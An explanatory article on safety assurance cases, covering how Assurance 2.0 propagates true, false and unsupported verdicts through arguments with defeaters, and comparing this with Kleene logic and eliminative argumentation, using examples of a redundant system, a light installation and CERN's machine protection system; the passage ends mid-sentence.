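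A doubt about the test can protect the useful claim from refutation, because the results then support neither the claim nor its negation. If a system fails three tests, its developer can question the oracle, and the verdict changes from false to unsupported. The system is still not approved, but readers will not see that the tests went badly unless they look at the underlying evidence.

The suspicion may be justified, particularly if there were already strong reasons to trust the system. But somebody then has to examine the three failures and the oracle. If the oracle was right, the claim is false again. If it was wrong, the engineers need a new oracle and a new run of tests. They might also use static analysis, which examines the program without running it. More tests with the same oracle could repeat its mistakes, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a different kind of evidence.

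## A redundant system: what a false subclaim does to the claim above it

A claim that test failures have made false usually sits near the bottom of an assurance case, with several more claims above it. Reviewers then have to decide what the failure means for those claims. The answer is easiest to see in an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, a fault-tolerant system called S with two redundant units, A and B. S is safe if either unit works. Suppose its developers write the simplest argument they can:

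- Parent claim: S is safe.
- First subclaim: A works.
- Second subclaim: B works.

The step is deductive, because two working units are more than enough to keep S safe. (This assumes, for now, that the units don't interfere with each other.) Engineers then test A and it fails, so the first subclaim is false. But B may still work, and if it does, S is still safe.

### Denying the antecedent

Someone who concluded that S is unsafe would be arguing as follows: if both units work, S is safe; the units do not both work; therefore S is not safe. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent (the "if" part of an implication). *Denying the Antecedent* (Stone, 2012) repeats a textbook example from Copi and Cohen. If Carl embezzled the college funds, he is guilty of a felony. Proof that he did not embezzle them doesn't clear him, because he may have committed some other felony.

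The inference fails because the consequent of an implication (the "then" part) can be either true or false when the antecedent is false. Godden and Walton (2004) explain in *Denying the Antecedent as a Legitimate Argumentative Strategy* that an implication is false only when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false.

A false antecedent causes a second problem, which Bloomfield and colleagues call "false implies everything". In classical logic, P ⊃ Q ("if P, then Q") means the same as ¬P ∨ Q ("not P, or Q"), so if P is false, the implication is true whatever Q is. With A broken, "if both units work, S is safe" and "if both units work, S is unsafe" are both true, so neither helps anyone decide whether S is safe.

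Bloomfield and colleagues judge the parent claim unsupported when a subclaim is false. The argument has lost a premise, so it can't show that the parent is true, and concluding that the parent is false would be denying the antecedent. They apply the same rule when a sideclaim is false. Every claim higher up also becomes unsupported, so the verdict of false does not spread beyond the claim first judged false.

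Godden and Walton reach a similar conclusion about debates. They think a critic may legitimately accept the implication in someone else's argument but deny its antecedent, provided she claims only that the other side has not established the conclusion, not that it is false. The other side then has the burden of proof again and can defend the premise or find another reason. An assessor who reports that A has failed is in the critic's position, and the developers can repair A or argue that B is enough by itself.

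### Comparison with Kleene's logic

This rule differs from the one in the three-valued logic that Stephen Kleene introduced in 1938, where "P and Q" is false whenever either part is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* gives the values as 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for the third value, and an "and" sentence takes the lowest value of its parts. Kleene wanted the third value for computations that may never produce an answer, but here it can mean "unsupported".

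The table compares the two rules for every pair of verdicts on the subclaims, assuming that any sideclaim is true and that nobody has raised an objection. The order of the subclaims makes no difference.

| One subclaim | The other subclaim | Parent claim, "S is safe" | Strong Kleene conjunction, "A works and B works" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
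| unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| true | false | unsupported | false |
| unsupported | false | unsupported | false |
| false | false | unsupported | false |

The rules differ in the last three rows because they apply to different sentences. Kleene's applies to the combined premise, "A works and B works", which is false if A has failed. The parent claim is a separate sentence, "S is safe", connected to the premise only by an implication from premise to parent. If the premise is true, the parent is true. If the premise has either of the other values, nothing follows about the parent, so it is unsupported.

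Even if both units have failed, as in the last row, reviewers can't conclude from the developers' argument alone that S is unsafe. The argument covers only what is enough for safety, not what is necessary. S might have a third safeguard that the argument leaves out, or be safe because it is switched off. Most engineers would still say that S is unsafe, and they would probably be right, but to show this, reviewers need a further premise, that S is safe *only* if at least one of the units works.

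### When false may pass upward

People often add an "only if" without noticing. A reviewer can read "S is safe if both units work" as "S is safe only if both units work", which treats a sufficient condition as necessary. Stone discusses a child who makes the reverse mistake. The child's father forbids basketball before homework, and the child concludes that the father must say yes once the homework is done, which treats a necessary condition as sufficient.

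A false subclaim does make the parent claim false if the subclaims together are equivalent to the parent, given the sideclaim. Bloomfield and colleagues recognize this exception for assurance cases. Godden and Walton make the same point with the statements "Alfred is Betty's father" and "Betty is Alfred's daughter", which are equivalent, so denying the first refutes the second.

The effect of a false subclaim therefore depends on the parent claim. If the parent were "S has full redundancy", meaning that both units work, A's failure would make it false, whereas the same failure leaves "S is safe" unsupported.

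A false subclaim refutes the parent claim if the parent implies that subclaim, even if the parent is not equivalent to all its subclaims taken together. For example, if a car cannot be safe without working brakes, a brake failure refutes the claim that the car is safe, whatever the other subclaims are.

Clarissa, the software for Assurance 2.0, does not use the exception because it does not interpret the wording of claims. It cannot detect that "S has full redundancy" means the same as "A works and B works", while "S is safe" does not. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers use an exact defeater instead. Here, they would attach the claim "S does not have full redundancy" to the original claim, mark the new claim as the exact negation, and support it with the finding that A has failed. Under the proposed rules, this makes the original claim false. Developers can keep the old argument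 beneath the original claim, which the tool ignores while the exact defeater is in place.

With this method, people refute a claim by building an argument for its negation, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a positive counterargument. This takes more work than applying an automatic rule, but somebody has to write down the inference from the failure to the negated claim, so others can challenge it. If a reviewer tried to refute "S is safe" this way, they would have to write "A has failed, so S is not safe", and a colleague could easily object that B might still be working.

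Developers can also use exact defeaters to examine the effects of a hypothetical failure. They can temporarily assume "A does not work", use it as an exact defeater of "A works", and see which claims above it lose their support.

### "And" and "or" in the argument for S

The original argument requires both units to work, which is more than is necessary for S. One might try to fix this by joining the subclaims with "or". This would change the decomposition from conjunctive, where all the subclaims must hold, to disjunctive, where one is enough.

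Bloomfield and colleagues reject the disjunctive version for S. It would allow the developers to argue only that A works, although nobody knows in advance which unit will be working when S needs it. The developers could also overlook the case in which both units work and might interfere with each other.

They recommend a conjunctive decomposition with three subclaims: both units are working, only A is working, and only B is working. Taken literally, these cannot all be true at once. They make sense as claims about three scenarios:

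- S is safe when A and B both work.
- S is safe when A alone works.
- S is safe when B alone works.

The sideclaim must then be that these are the only scenarios to consider, so the developers have to rule out both units failing. The failure of A damages this argument much less. None of the three subclaims becomes false, because each describes what S would do in a given scenario, and S is now in the third. The sideclaim does become harder to defend, because S now depends entirely on B.

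Critics who want to show that S is unsafe need a different structure. Bloomfield and colleagues derive it from the positive argument in two moves. Let AB_ok, A_ok and B_ok stand for the three scenario claims, in the order above, and S_ok for "S is safe". The positive argument is

A_ok ∧ B_ok ∧ AB_ok ⊃ S_ok

The first move negates both sides:

¬(A_ok ∧ B_ok ∧ AB_ok) ⊃ ¬S_ok

The second applies De Morgan's law, by which "these are not all true" means the same as "at least one of these is false":

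¬A_ok ∨ ¬B_ok ∨ ¬AB_ok ⊃ ¬S_ok

The second move is always valid. The first is denying the antecedent again. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that it needs careful justification, but it is valid if the original implication is really an equivalence.

The scenario wording helps justify it. If "S is safe" means that S is safe in every scenario that can arise, one dangerous scenario makes the claim false. Critics must also show that the scenario can arise, since danger when A alone works would not matter if B could never fail. If A_ok and B_ok simply meant "A works" and "B works", the last formula would imply that S is unsafe as soon as either unit fails, which is wrong for a redundant system.

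The two kinds of argument therefore tend to need different connectives. A critic needs only one way for S to go wrong to show that it is unsafe, so "or" is natural, whereas its developers have to deal with all of them to show that it is safe, which requires "and".

Bloomfield and colleagues considered having the tool switch between the two automatically, but chose to provide a separate disjunctive step, so developers have to make the choice deliberately and assessors can see it. The parent of a disjunctive step is true if its sideclaim and at least one subclaim are true, and is otherwise unsupported. Even if every subclaim is false, the parent is unsupported rather than false, which matters for arguments that try to establish safety by refuting every reason for danger.

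Bloomfield and colleagues prefer "and" to "or" even when developers offer a second, separate argument for the same claim in case assessors dislike the first. With "or", the developers could finish the first argument and never write the second. "And" ensures that they write both, but if the assessors reject the first argument, the parent claim becomes unsupported however good the second one is. The developers would have to remove the rejected argument before the second could support the claim.

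Bloomfield and colleagues have found only one positive use of "or" appropriate, in templates that developers reuse for several designs. If one design establishes a claim by subcase Q and another by subcase R, the template can include both, and the developers fill in the one that applies. These developers know which design they are using, whereas the developers of S don't know which unit will fail.

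### What the rule costs

The rule avoids a fallacy, but five of the six rows in the table give the parent claim the same verdict. "S is safe" is unsupported whether nobody has tested either unit, A has failed, or both have failed. In the first situation the engineers may only need to run some tests, while in the last S is probably dangerous. The subclaims still show the difference, but in a large assurance case they may be many levels below the claim that a decision-maker reads.

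Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity with objections. A claim can be unsupported because an objection to it is correct or because nobody has finished investigating the objection, and users have to check the verdict on the objection to find out which. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that any rule for spreading doubt through an argument is open to dispute, and write that one purpose of their own is to direct attention to the parts of a case that most need it. By that standard, a failed unit should stand out more than an untested one. The tool could flag any unsupported claim that has a false claim somewhere beneath it, without changing any verdicts.

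Numerical confidence does not solve the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using it alongside the logical verdicts, which remain the main test. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, when an unresolved objection makes a claim unsupported, any probability for that claim or those above it is meaningless. Bloomfield and colleagues are a little more permissive and let the tool calculate approximate figures for unfinished cases to show progress or guide effort.

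In the tool's default calculation, doubt is 1 minus confidence, and the doubt in a parent claim is the sum of the doubts in its subclaims. Once A has failed, the doubt in "A works" is 1, so confidence in "S is safe" falls to zero, even if B is 99% likely to work. The zero means only that this argument no longer supports the claim, so it adds nothing to the verdict "unsupported". Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025) instead use subjective logic, which passes disbelief up the argument separately from uncertainty.

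Stone thinks a false antecedent can do more than remove support. In his view it cannot prove that the conclusion is false, but it can be evidence that the conclusion is probably false. Elementary probability supports part of this. Assume that S is certain to be safe when both units work. If reviewers then learn only that the units do not both work, the probability that S is safe becomes

P(safe | not both work) = [P(safe) − P(both work)] / [1 − P(both work)]

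This can never be higher than P(safe), the probability before they learned of the failure, and it is lower unless they were already certain that S was safe. So the news does count against the parent claim. How much it counts depends on the system. Suppose reviewers had put the probability that both units work at 98%:

| Probability that S is safe, before the news | After the news | How the units fail |
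|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.5% | They rarely fail together. |
| 99% | 50% | Half the time, they fail together. |

In the first row, S is still very probably safe, so Stone's argument gives a reason for slightly more doubt but is far from a disproof. In the second row, S is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Godden and Zenker (2015), in *Denying antecedents and affirming consequents*, object to views like Stone's because the premises do not justify the conclusion without additional assumptions. For S, the missing assumption is about how often the units fail together, which the developers' argument does not address.

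This is a good reason not to let the tool turn "A has failed" into "S is probably unsafe". It is also a reason for reviewers to find out why A failed. If the cause was a worn part, B may be unaffected. If it was a software fault and B runs the same software, B could fail in the same conditions. The reviewers should then try to build an argument for "S is not safe". If they succeed, they can attach it as an exact defeater, and the verdict on "S is safe" will change from unsupported to false.

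## A newly installed light: how defeaters at two levels change the verdicts

Most objections are less precise than "S is not safe". A reviewer is more likely to write "Has anyone checked the power supply?" or "This step looks too quick", neither of which negates a claim in the case. Bloomfield and colleagues call such objections exploratory defeaters and give them less power than exact defeaters.

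### The rules for exploratory and exact defeaters

An exploratory defeater can point to any part of an argument. If it points to a claim or another defeater, it affects what it points to. If it points to a step or a piece of evidence, it affects the claim directly above that step or evidence. Suppose an electrician tests a light switch with a meter, and someone objects that the meter's battery was flat. The objection points to the test record and affects the claim that describes the record. An exact defeater can point only to a claim or another defeater, since a test record has no negation.

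The effect then depends on the verdict on the defeater's own claim:

| Verdict on the defeater | If it is exploratory, the affected claim is | If it is exact, the claim it points to is |
|---|---|---|
| true (sustained) | unsupported | false |
| unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| false (refuted) | whatever it would be without the defeater | true |

An exploratory defeater overrides all support for the claim it challenges until somebody refutes the defeater. If an unanswered remark challenges the claim that the switch works, even ten good tests of the switch won't change the verdict.

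Refuting an exploratory defeater, as in the last row of the table, only restores the claim's earlier verdict, which need not be "true". If nobody has written an argument for "The switch works", the claim stays unsupported even after the electrician shows that the battery was charged. By contrast, refuting the exact defeater "The switch does not work" makes "The switch works" true, even if the claim has no other argument.

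A sustained exploratory defeater does not make its target false, since the switch may work perfectly and the battery may have been flat. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude only that the affected claim is in dispute, and that somebody must revise it or the argument for it. They do not try to derive a new conclusion from the two claims together.

People also have to judge whether an objection is relevant, since the tool treats every true defeater as relevant. Suppose someone attaches "The lampshade is ugly" to "The switch works". If the lampshade is ugly, nobody can refute the objection, and the claim about the switch stays unsupported until somebody removes the objection or sets it aside by hand. Critics can avoid this problem by saying in the objection why it matters. For example, an electrician can check "The lampshade presses on the switch and jams it" and refute it if it is false.

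### The light, claim by claim

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with a light an electrician has just installed. The top claim is that the light is OK. Its three subclaims are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and its sideclaim is that these are the only cases to consider. All four are true, so the top claim is true.

Someone then attaches an exploratory defeater to the sideclaim, objecting that the three cases are not enough because a light that works today may soon fail. The defeater has nothing beneath it yet, but it already makes the sideclaim and the top claim unsupported.

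To investigate, the developers list three ways the objection could be right. The bulb could be OK now but wear out, and the switch or the wiring could be OK now but soon fail. Any one of these would sustain the objection, so the decomposition is disjunctive.

The developers investigate only the bulb further. They plan to use long-life bulbs, so they attach an exact defeater, "The bulb has a long life", to the claim that the bulb wears out. They write the argument for this defeater as a template for several installations. The template requires the bulb to be new and to be either an LED or labelled as lasting 10,000 hours. In this installation, the evidence shows that it is an LED.

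The verdicts, from the bottom up, are as follows:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bulb is a new LED. | true | The evidence is present. |
| The bulb is new, with a label promising 10,000 hours. | unsupported | This installation does not use the label. |
| The bulb has a long life. (exact defeater) | true | One of the two claims above is enough. |
| The bulb is OK now but wears out. | false | The exact defeater is true. |
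| The switch is OK now but may soon fail. | unsupported | Nobody has investigated it. |
| The wiring is OK now but may soon fail. | unsupported | Nobody has investigated it. |
| The three cases are not enough. (the objection) | unsupported | None of the three possible failures is true. |
| The three cases are the only ones to consider. (sideclaim) | unsupported | The objection is not refuted. |
| The light is OK. (top claim) | unsupported | The sideclaim is not true. |

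The top claim is unsupported even though the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work and the developers have ruled out one of the three possible failures. The LED evidence changed the verdict on the bulb wearing out from unsupported to false, but the objection would have been unsupported even without that evidence.

Similar evidence about the switch and the wiring would not have refuted the objection either, because a disjunctive step never makes its parent false. That rule is reasonable here because nobody has shown that the list of failures is complete, and a leaking roof, for example, could also put out the light.

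Whether the defeater is exact depends on wording that the tool cannot check. "The bulb has a long life" and "The bulb is OK now but wears out" are not strict opposites, because both are false of a bulb that is already dead. This doesn't matter here because the main argument has shown that the bulb works. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that the written justification explain why one claim negates the other, and suggest refining the claims if necessary. A safer pair would be "The bulb will be working a year from now" and "The bulb will not be working a year from now".

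### If the objection is right

Bloomfield and colleagues developed the objection at length to demonstrate the rules. In practice, they would sustain it at once with an assumption, for example that the light could fail in the near future. Assumptions count as true, so the objection becomes true. The sideclaim and the top claim are still unsupported.

Only the verdict on the objection has changed, from "unsupported" to "true", but the developers now need to revise the main argument, and perhaps the light as well, rather than finish investigating the objection. Readers can tell a confirmed doubt from an open one by the verdict on the defeater. If that verdict is "unsupported", they should also check whether there is anything beneath the defeater, because an unexamined objection gets the same verdict as a partly examined one.

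The objection is nearly the negation of the sideclaim. If the developers had marked it as an exact defeater, sustaining it would have made the sideclaim false. The top claim would still have been unsupported, because a false sideclaim does not refute its parent. This is the right result, since the light may last for years even though the argument for it did not consider the future.

To repair the argument, the developers might add a concretion step under the top claim to define "OK". It would mean that the light works now and that they can expect it to keep working for a stated time and pattern of use. They could make "expect" more precise by turning it into a claim about probability. The argument then divides into a branch about the present and a branch about the future.

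The developers can move much of the objection's subcase into the branch about the future and negate its claims. One failure was enough to sustain the objection, but the light will last only if all three parts last, so "or" becomes "and". The LED evidence, which made no difference to the top claim before, now supports one of the three subclaims the branch needs. The top claim stays unsupported until the developers find evidence that the switch and the wiring will last too.

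The underlying problem may have been the missing definition. Bloomfield and colleagues remark that in a more complete case, the defeater would probably challenge the missing concretion step, because the developers had assumed without saying so that "OK" meant "OK now". The person who objected noticed that something was wrong but attached the objection to the list of parts. This did not matter much, since the top claim became unsupported anyway and the developers had to find out why.

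### If the objection is wrong

To refute the objection, the developers need counter-evidence or an exact defeater. An exploratory defeater is not enough, even if it is true. Suppose the electrician answers the complaint about the flat battery with "You never looked at the meter". If she is right, the complaint is unsupported, but it still leaves the claim about the switch unsupported. She has to show that the battery was charged. This rule is strict but reasonable, because a critic with poor grounds may still be right.

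The developers of the light therefore attach an exact defeater to the objection. The objection is that the three cases are not enough, so the exact defeater must be that they are enough, which is the sideclaim again. If the sideclaim is A, the objection is "not A" and the reply is "not not A", which in classical logic means the same as A. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such a series of defeaters achieves nothing.

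The propagation rules do not, however, prevent the developers from copying the original argument for the sideclaim and placing it beneath the new exact defeater. The defeater would then be true, the objection false, and the sideclaim and the top claim true again. Every verdict would look right, although nobody had considered whether the light would last.

The reply has to contain something new. Suppose the developers produce the customer's contract, which requires only that the light work when the electrician hands it over. The bulb, the switch and the wiring are then enough to support the claim, because it does not cover future failures. The exact defeater is true for a reason the original argument did not include. The objection is therefore false, and the sideclaim and the top claim both return to their original verdict of true.

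A further doubt, three levels of defeater away from the main argument, can undo all of these verdicts. If somebody says the contract is last year's version, the claim directly above the contract becomes unsupported. So does the exact defeater, and then the objection, which had been false. The sideclaim and the top claim also become unsupported.

Bloomfield and colleagues advise that developers should usually aim lower-level defeaters at the claims beneath an objection rather than at the objection itself. The advice makes empty contradiction less likely. "The bulb has a long life" follows it by disputing one reason for thinking the light will fail. But under the rule for disjunctive steps, that defeater could not have refuted the objection in their own example. Developers who follow the advice may still need an exact defeater on the objection itself, with an argument that the critic's list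 of reasons is complete and that every reason on it is wrong.

### Even and odd levels

With several levels of defeater, readers can easily lose track of which verdicts the developers want. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest counting the defeaters above an argument. If the number is even, including zero, the argument is positive, and its developers want to show that its top claim is true. If the number is odd, the argument is negative, and they want to show that the claim is false.

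| Part of the case for the light | Defeaters above it | Kind | Verdict the developers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument that the light is OK | 0 | positive | true |
| The argument that the three cases are not enough | 1 | negative | false |
| The argument from the contract that they are enough | 2 | positive | true |
| Any argument that the contract is out of date | 3 | negative | false |

The tool calculates verdicts the same way at every level, and "true" always means the same thing. Only the developers' aim changes. In a finished case, they should have sustained every positive subcase and refuted every negative one, except for objections they have accepted as residual risks.

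The count also helps reviewers notice a suspicious "or", since an "or" is normal in a negative argument but rare in a positive one. The choice between an LED and a labeled bulb has two defeaters above it, so it is an "or" in a positive argument. This one is acceptable because it belongs to a template.

### What happens to answered objections

After a repair, the original objection no longer applies. The developers can mark it as "addressed", and the tool then treats it and its subcase as a comment. Later readers may find the comment puzzling because it refers to an argument that is no longer there. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggest adding a description of the problem and how the developers solved it. Another option is to rewrite the objection's subcase to show why the objection fails against the new argument.

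Because a full refutation can be tedious, Bloomfield and Rushby also let developers who are satisfied that an objection is wrong leave the refutation incomplete, explain their reasons and manually mark the objection as addressed. This is sensible for trivial objections such as the one about the lampshade. But an objection can then stop affecting the verdicts because somebody marked it as addressed, and readers have only the explanation to judge whether that was justified. If the assessors find the developers' informal answer unconvincing, Bloomfield and Rushby think it appropriate for each side to build a subcase.

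Opinions differ on whether assessors should see the old objections. Some people want assessors to review the finished argument independently of its developers, and the tool can hide defeaters for this purpose. Shankar, a colleague of Bloomfield, says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". But assessors may share the earlier critics' doubts, and in the example of the light, hiding the objections could also mislead them. If the developers rely on the contract, the document that limits the meaning of "OK" appears only beneath a refuted objection, so an assessor who reads only the main argument could believe that it covers the light's future.

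Objections raised in one case can also be useful in others. *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, by Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, keeps the same rules for several levels of defeater and builds well-known objections into reusable templates. Anyone who applies a template must refute each objection or justify accepting the risk. A template for electric lights could include "The light may soon fail", so that the next electrician would have to address that objection before the top claim could be judged true. These objections cover only problems that somebody has already thought of.

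### Whether doubt should also spread downward

The scheme passes verdicts only upward, from evidence toward the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss the objection that doubt should spread downward too. If someone challenges a concretion step just below the top claim, the developers may have misunderstood what they were supposed to establish, and everything further down may be an argument for the wrong claim.

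This could easily happen with the light. Suppose the customer explains that "OK" means working for a year. The top claim becomes unsupported, but the claims that the bulb, switch and wiring are OK are still marked true, even though the electrician's tests showed only that the light came on. Someone looking at the diagram could think that the work on those three claims is finished.

Bloomfield and colleagues reply that no calculation can determine which parts of a disputed argument need to change. They think upward propagation is an effective and easily understood way to check validity and direct attention to likely faults.

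An earlier method did let doubt spread both up and down the argument. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid describe how to update a GSN safety case when the system, the evidence or the regulations change. A challenge to a claim raises questions about the claims it supports and the material beneath it. A challenge to a claim's context, such as an aircraft's operating limits, extends to every claim further down that depends on the same context.

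Kelly and McDermid call these effects "potential" and describe their approach as pessimistic. An engineer decides which of the affected parts need to change and can record the reasons for leaving the others alone. In one of their examples, a nuclear reactor's control system must respond in less than 5 seconds. The calculated worst case was 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds, but engineers then discover a flaw in the software that did the calculation. An engineer could decide that the tests are enough for now, although the argument would be weaker without the calculation. Under the three-verdict scheme, if the tests and the calculation were both subclaims of an ordinary step, the claim about the 5-second limit would be unsupported until somebody repaired or removed the calculation.

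In their method, the engineer repairs the argument from the top down, starting with the highest damaged claim and checking whether it and each claim below it need new wording, until the argument reaches the evidence again. For instance, if the corrected software gave a worst case of 2.9 seconds, the 2.7-second claim would have to change, but the claim about the 5-second limit would not.

Under both approaches, a person must decide what to change, but each directs that person's attention to different places. For the light, the better approach depends on how the developers worded the subclaims. "The bulb works now" is still true after the customer's explanation, so it would be wrong to mark it unsupported, although it no longer proves enough. "The bulb is OK" was judged true under the old definition of "OK", and the new definition has changed what the claim means. Clarissa cannot tell these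 situations apart because it does not interpret the wording of claims. It could instead flag everything beneath a challenged definition for review without changing any verdicts, but if the definition were near the top, users would have to review almost the whole case.

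## Eliminative argumentation: arguing for safety by refuting every reason for danger

Eliminative argumentation begins with the objections, which in the case for the light came after the reasons to think that it worked. Engineers list the reasons a claim might be wrong, try to refute each one, and become more confident in the claim as fewer reasons remain.

The idea comes from Francis Bacon, who in 1620 criticized drawing general conclusions from lists of favorable examples. According to *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016), Bacon thought that a general rule gains support when it holds in more kinds of relevant circumstances, and that a single counterexample refutes it. In the 20th century, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned this "eliminative induction" into a more exact method. One of his examples was Karl von Frisch's research on whether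 bees can tell colors apart. Von Frisch placed sugar on blue cardboard to see whether bees would return to it. Bees that returned might have been following the shape or the smell, so he varied those too, since repeating the original trial would not have ruled them out, however many times he did it.

### Confidence maps

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein adapted eliminative induction for assurance cases at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their paper *Eliminative Induction* uses a medical device's keypad as its example. They draw a "confidence map", a diagram of claims, evidence, rules of inference and the doubts about each.

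One claim is that the keypad markings are unambiguous. It would be wrong if experts found an ambiguity in the design, or if users made mistakes because they misread the keys. The developers have evidence against both possibilities: a design review that found no ambiguities, and logs that show no user errors. An ordinary safety case might stop there. In a confidence map, the developers go on to look for doubts about the evidence and about what they infer from it:

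| Evidence | Doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | The experts reviewed an old version of the design. | eliminated |
| Design review | The review process was deficient. | eliminated |
| User logs | The logs are inaccurate. | eliminated |
| User logs | There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity. | eliminated |
| User logs | The users were not typical. | open |
| User logs | The conditions of use were not typical. | open |

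Goodenough and his coauthors write the result as 4|6, or "four out of six", and call it a Baconian probability. They don't count the two original doubts, because these six more specific ones have replaced them.

Anyone could keep adding doubts. For example, the developers eliminated the doubt about the review process by claiming that the process followed accepted practice, but a critic could ask how they know that. Goodenough and colleagues stop when a point seems so obvious that further argument would add no confidence, and they mark that place on the map. Where to stop is a judgment that reviewers can dispute. Goodenough and colleagues admit that it is "disturbing for most people" at first that possible doubts never run out, but they point out that new information can always force developers to revise a safety case.

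On this view, evidence is useful only if it eliminates a doubt. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) discusses a doubt that 15,000 successful tests would eliminate. Once the system has passed them, passing another 15,000 doesn't increase the number of doubts eliminated. By Good's measure, however, twice as many passes have twice the weight if the tests are independent and reviewers are comparing two fixed failure rates.

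### What the count is worth

A Baconian probability can't be reduced like a fraction, because two doubts remain at 2|4 but only one at 1|2. A value of 0|4 means that nobody has eliminated any of the four doubts, not that the claim is false.

Goodenough and colleagues use a program made of four blocks of code to explain how this count differs from ordinary probability. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that makes every run through the block fail. A single successful test runs through three of the blocks, which rules out three of the four doubts and raises the count from 0|4 to 3|4. The ordinary probability hardly changes. If each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an error, the chance that the program has none rises from 99.6% to 99.9%. They prefer the count because it shows why the test should make people more confident. Someone deciding whether to run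 the program might still prefer the percentage.

The same test gives a different count if developers list their doubts by path. This program has only two possible paths, and the test followed one of them, so the count is 1|2 instead of 3|4. Goodenough and his coauthors conclude that people cannot compare counts from different arguments, and they pay more attention to the number of doubts left, which is one in both cases.

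Graydon, a researcher at NASA, thinks the problem is more serious. Cohen's Baconian probabilities were ranks. He ordered the tests for each kind of hypothesis, usually with the most revealing first, and each test repeated the conditions of all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passed the fourth test therefore always had more support than one that passed only the third, though nobody could say how much more. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein dropped the order and counted all doubts equally, so an argument with a better count than another may have weaker support.

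Graydon gives an example with two doubts about a software test report. The engineers may have tested the wrong version, or a random memory error may have corrupted the report while somebody was writing it. Eliminating either doubt gives a count of 1|2, but almost anyone would rather know that the engineers had tested the right version.

Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein had already responded to this objection in 2013, in a passage Graydon quotes. They said developers would not list trivial doubts to make their confidence look higher, just as they would not fill a safety case with extremely unlikely hazards. Graydon replies that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts, as the example of blocks and paths shows. Counting the doubts left has the same weakness. In the keypad example, the developers could merge the last two into "The trials were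 not typical of real use", leaving only one.

Graydon allowed that the count might still be useful, but he knew of no study that had weighed its benefits against its potential to mislead people. He recommended renaming it and warning readers that nobody had validated it. The 2012 report itself said that much work remained to show that the approach was useful in practice.

Like the older two-verdict scheme, the count doesn't distinguish a doubt that nobody has investigated from one that has turned out to be right, because both are "not eliminated". Goodenough and his coauthors recognize that some doubts, if correct, would make the claim false, but they consider this irrelevant because their aim is to eliminate doubts.

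Some later work replaces the count with ratings. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough, Weinstock and colleagues (2023) rate confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high, and ask developers to justify each rating. In one example, code inspection and unit tests give moderate confidence in eliminating the doubt that a sorting routine has a defect, and a formal proof would raise the rating to high. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) develops Certus, a language in which engineers describe their belief in phrases such as "very high" and software combines these judgments up through the argument.

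### Experience in practice

Several teams have used eliminative argumentation on real systems. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce as one report of success.

The best-known public example concerns the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Its machine protection system must remove the particle beams before they damage the accelerator. In 2023, Millet, Diemert and colleagues described an eliminative assurance case for this system. They wanted a realistic example, because most published assurance arguments exist to introduce a new technique and rely on generic claims such as "All hazards have been identified". Their case has 509 nodes and took about three months to write. They checked it with CERN experts and made it public.

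The measured size and time show that the method is practical for a system of this kind, but not whether it revealed dangers that a positive argument would have missed. To find out, separate teams could write the two kinds of case for the same system, ideally one with known faults, and compare what they found.

In later work on the CERN system, *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation (EA)* (Rees, Casey and colleagues, 2023) explores how the method could also help choose performance indicators, the figures that operators should monitor once a system is running. The method suits this task because many doubts about a safety case concern things that could change during operation. Diemert and his coauthors also applied their rating system to part of a safety case for air traffic control. Their argument includes a plan for adding evidence that will become available later.

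BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, prepared six assurance cases between 2010 and 2016 using GSN and Bayesian belief networks, which calculate how probabilities depend on one another. It switched to eliminative induction for its 2018 certification. The company reports that the new approach lets people doubt the structure of an argument as well as the evidence, and that it "appears to ensure that the Assurance Case is more honest". This is an experienced user's opinion, and the certification itself is weak evidence for the method, since the six earlier cases had also satisfied the auditors.

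### Refuting every reason under the three-verdict rules

Assurance 2.0 normally uses positive arguments, but Bloomfield and colleagues also want it to support eliminative ones. In their example of the newly installed light, the top claim is that the light is OK, and the developers attach the exact defeater "The light is faulty". Beneath it they add an "or" step listing the reasons why the light could be faulty, and refute each one. This is supposed to make the exact defeater false, and therefore the top claim true.

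The published rules do not produce this result, because an "or" step can make its parent true but never false. Suppose the reasons are that the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty, and tests refute all three. The verdicts are then as follows:

| Claim | Verdict under the published rules | Verdict the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| The bulb is faulty. | false | false |
| The switch is faulty. | false | false |
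| The wiring is faulty. | false | false |
| The light is faulty. (exact defeater) | unsupported | false |
| The light is OK. (top claim) | unsupported | true |

This conflict follows from the rules, although Bloomfield and colleagues do not mention it. Their software did not yet support refutational reasoning, so they could not have found the problem by running the example. The rules work well when a reason for danger turns out to be true. If the switch is faulty, for example, the exact defeater is true and the top claim is false. But when developers refute every reason, the top claim gets no better verdict than if they had not started.

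The rule for "or" steps is still logically correct. If R₁ to Rₙ are the reasons on the list, the step says

R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ … ∨ Rₙ ⊃ the light is faulty

If none of the reasons is true, concluding that the light isn't faulty would be denying the antecedent. To refute "The light is faulty", the developers need the implication in the other direction:

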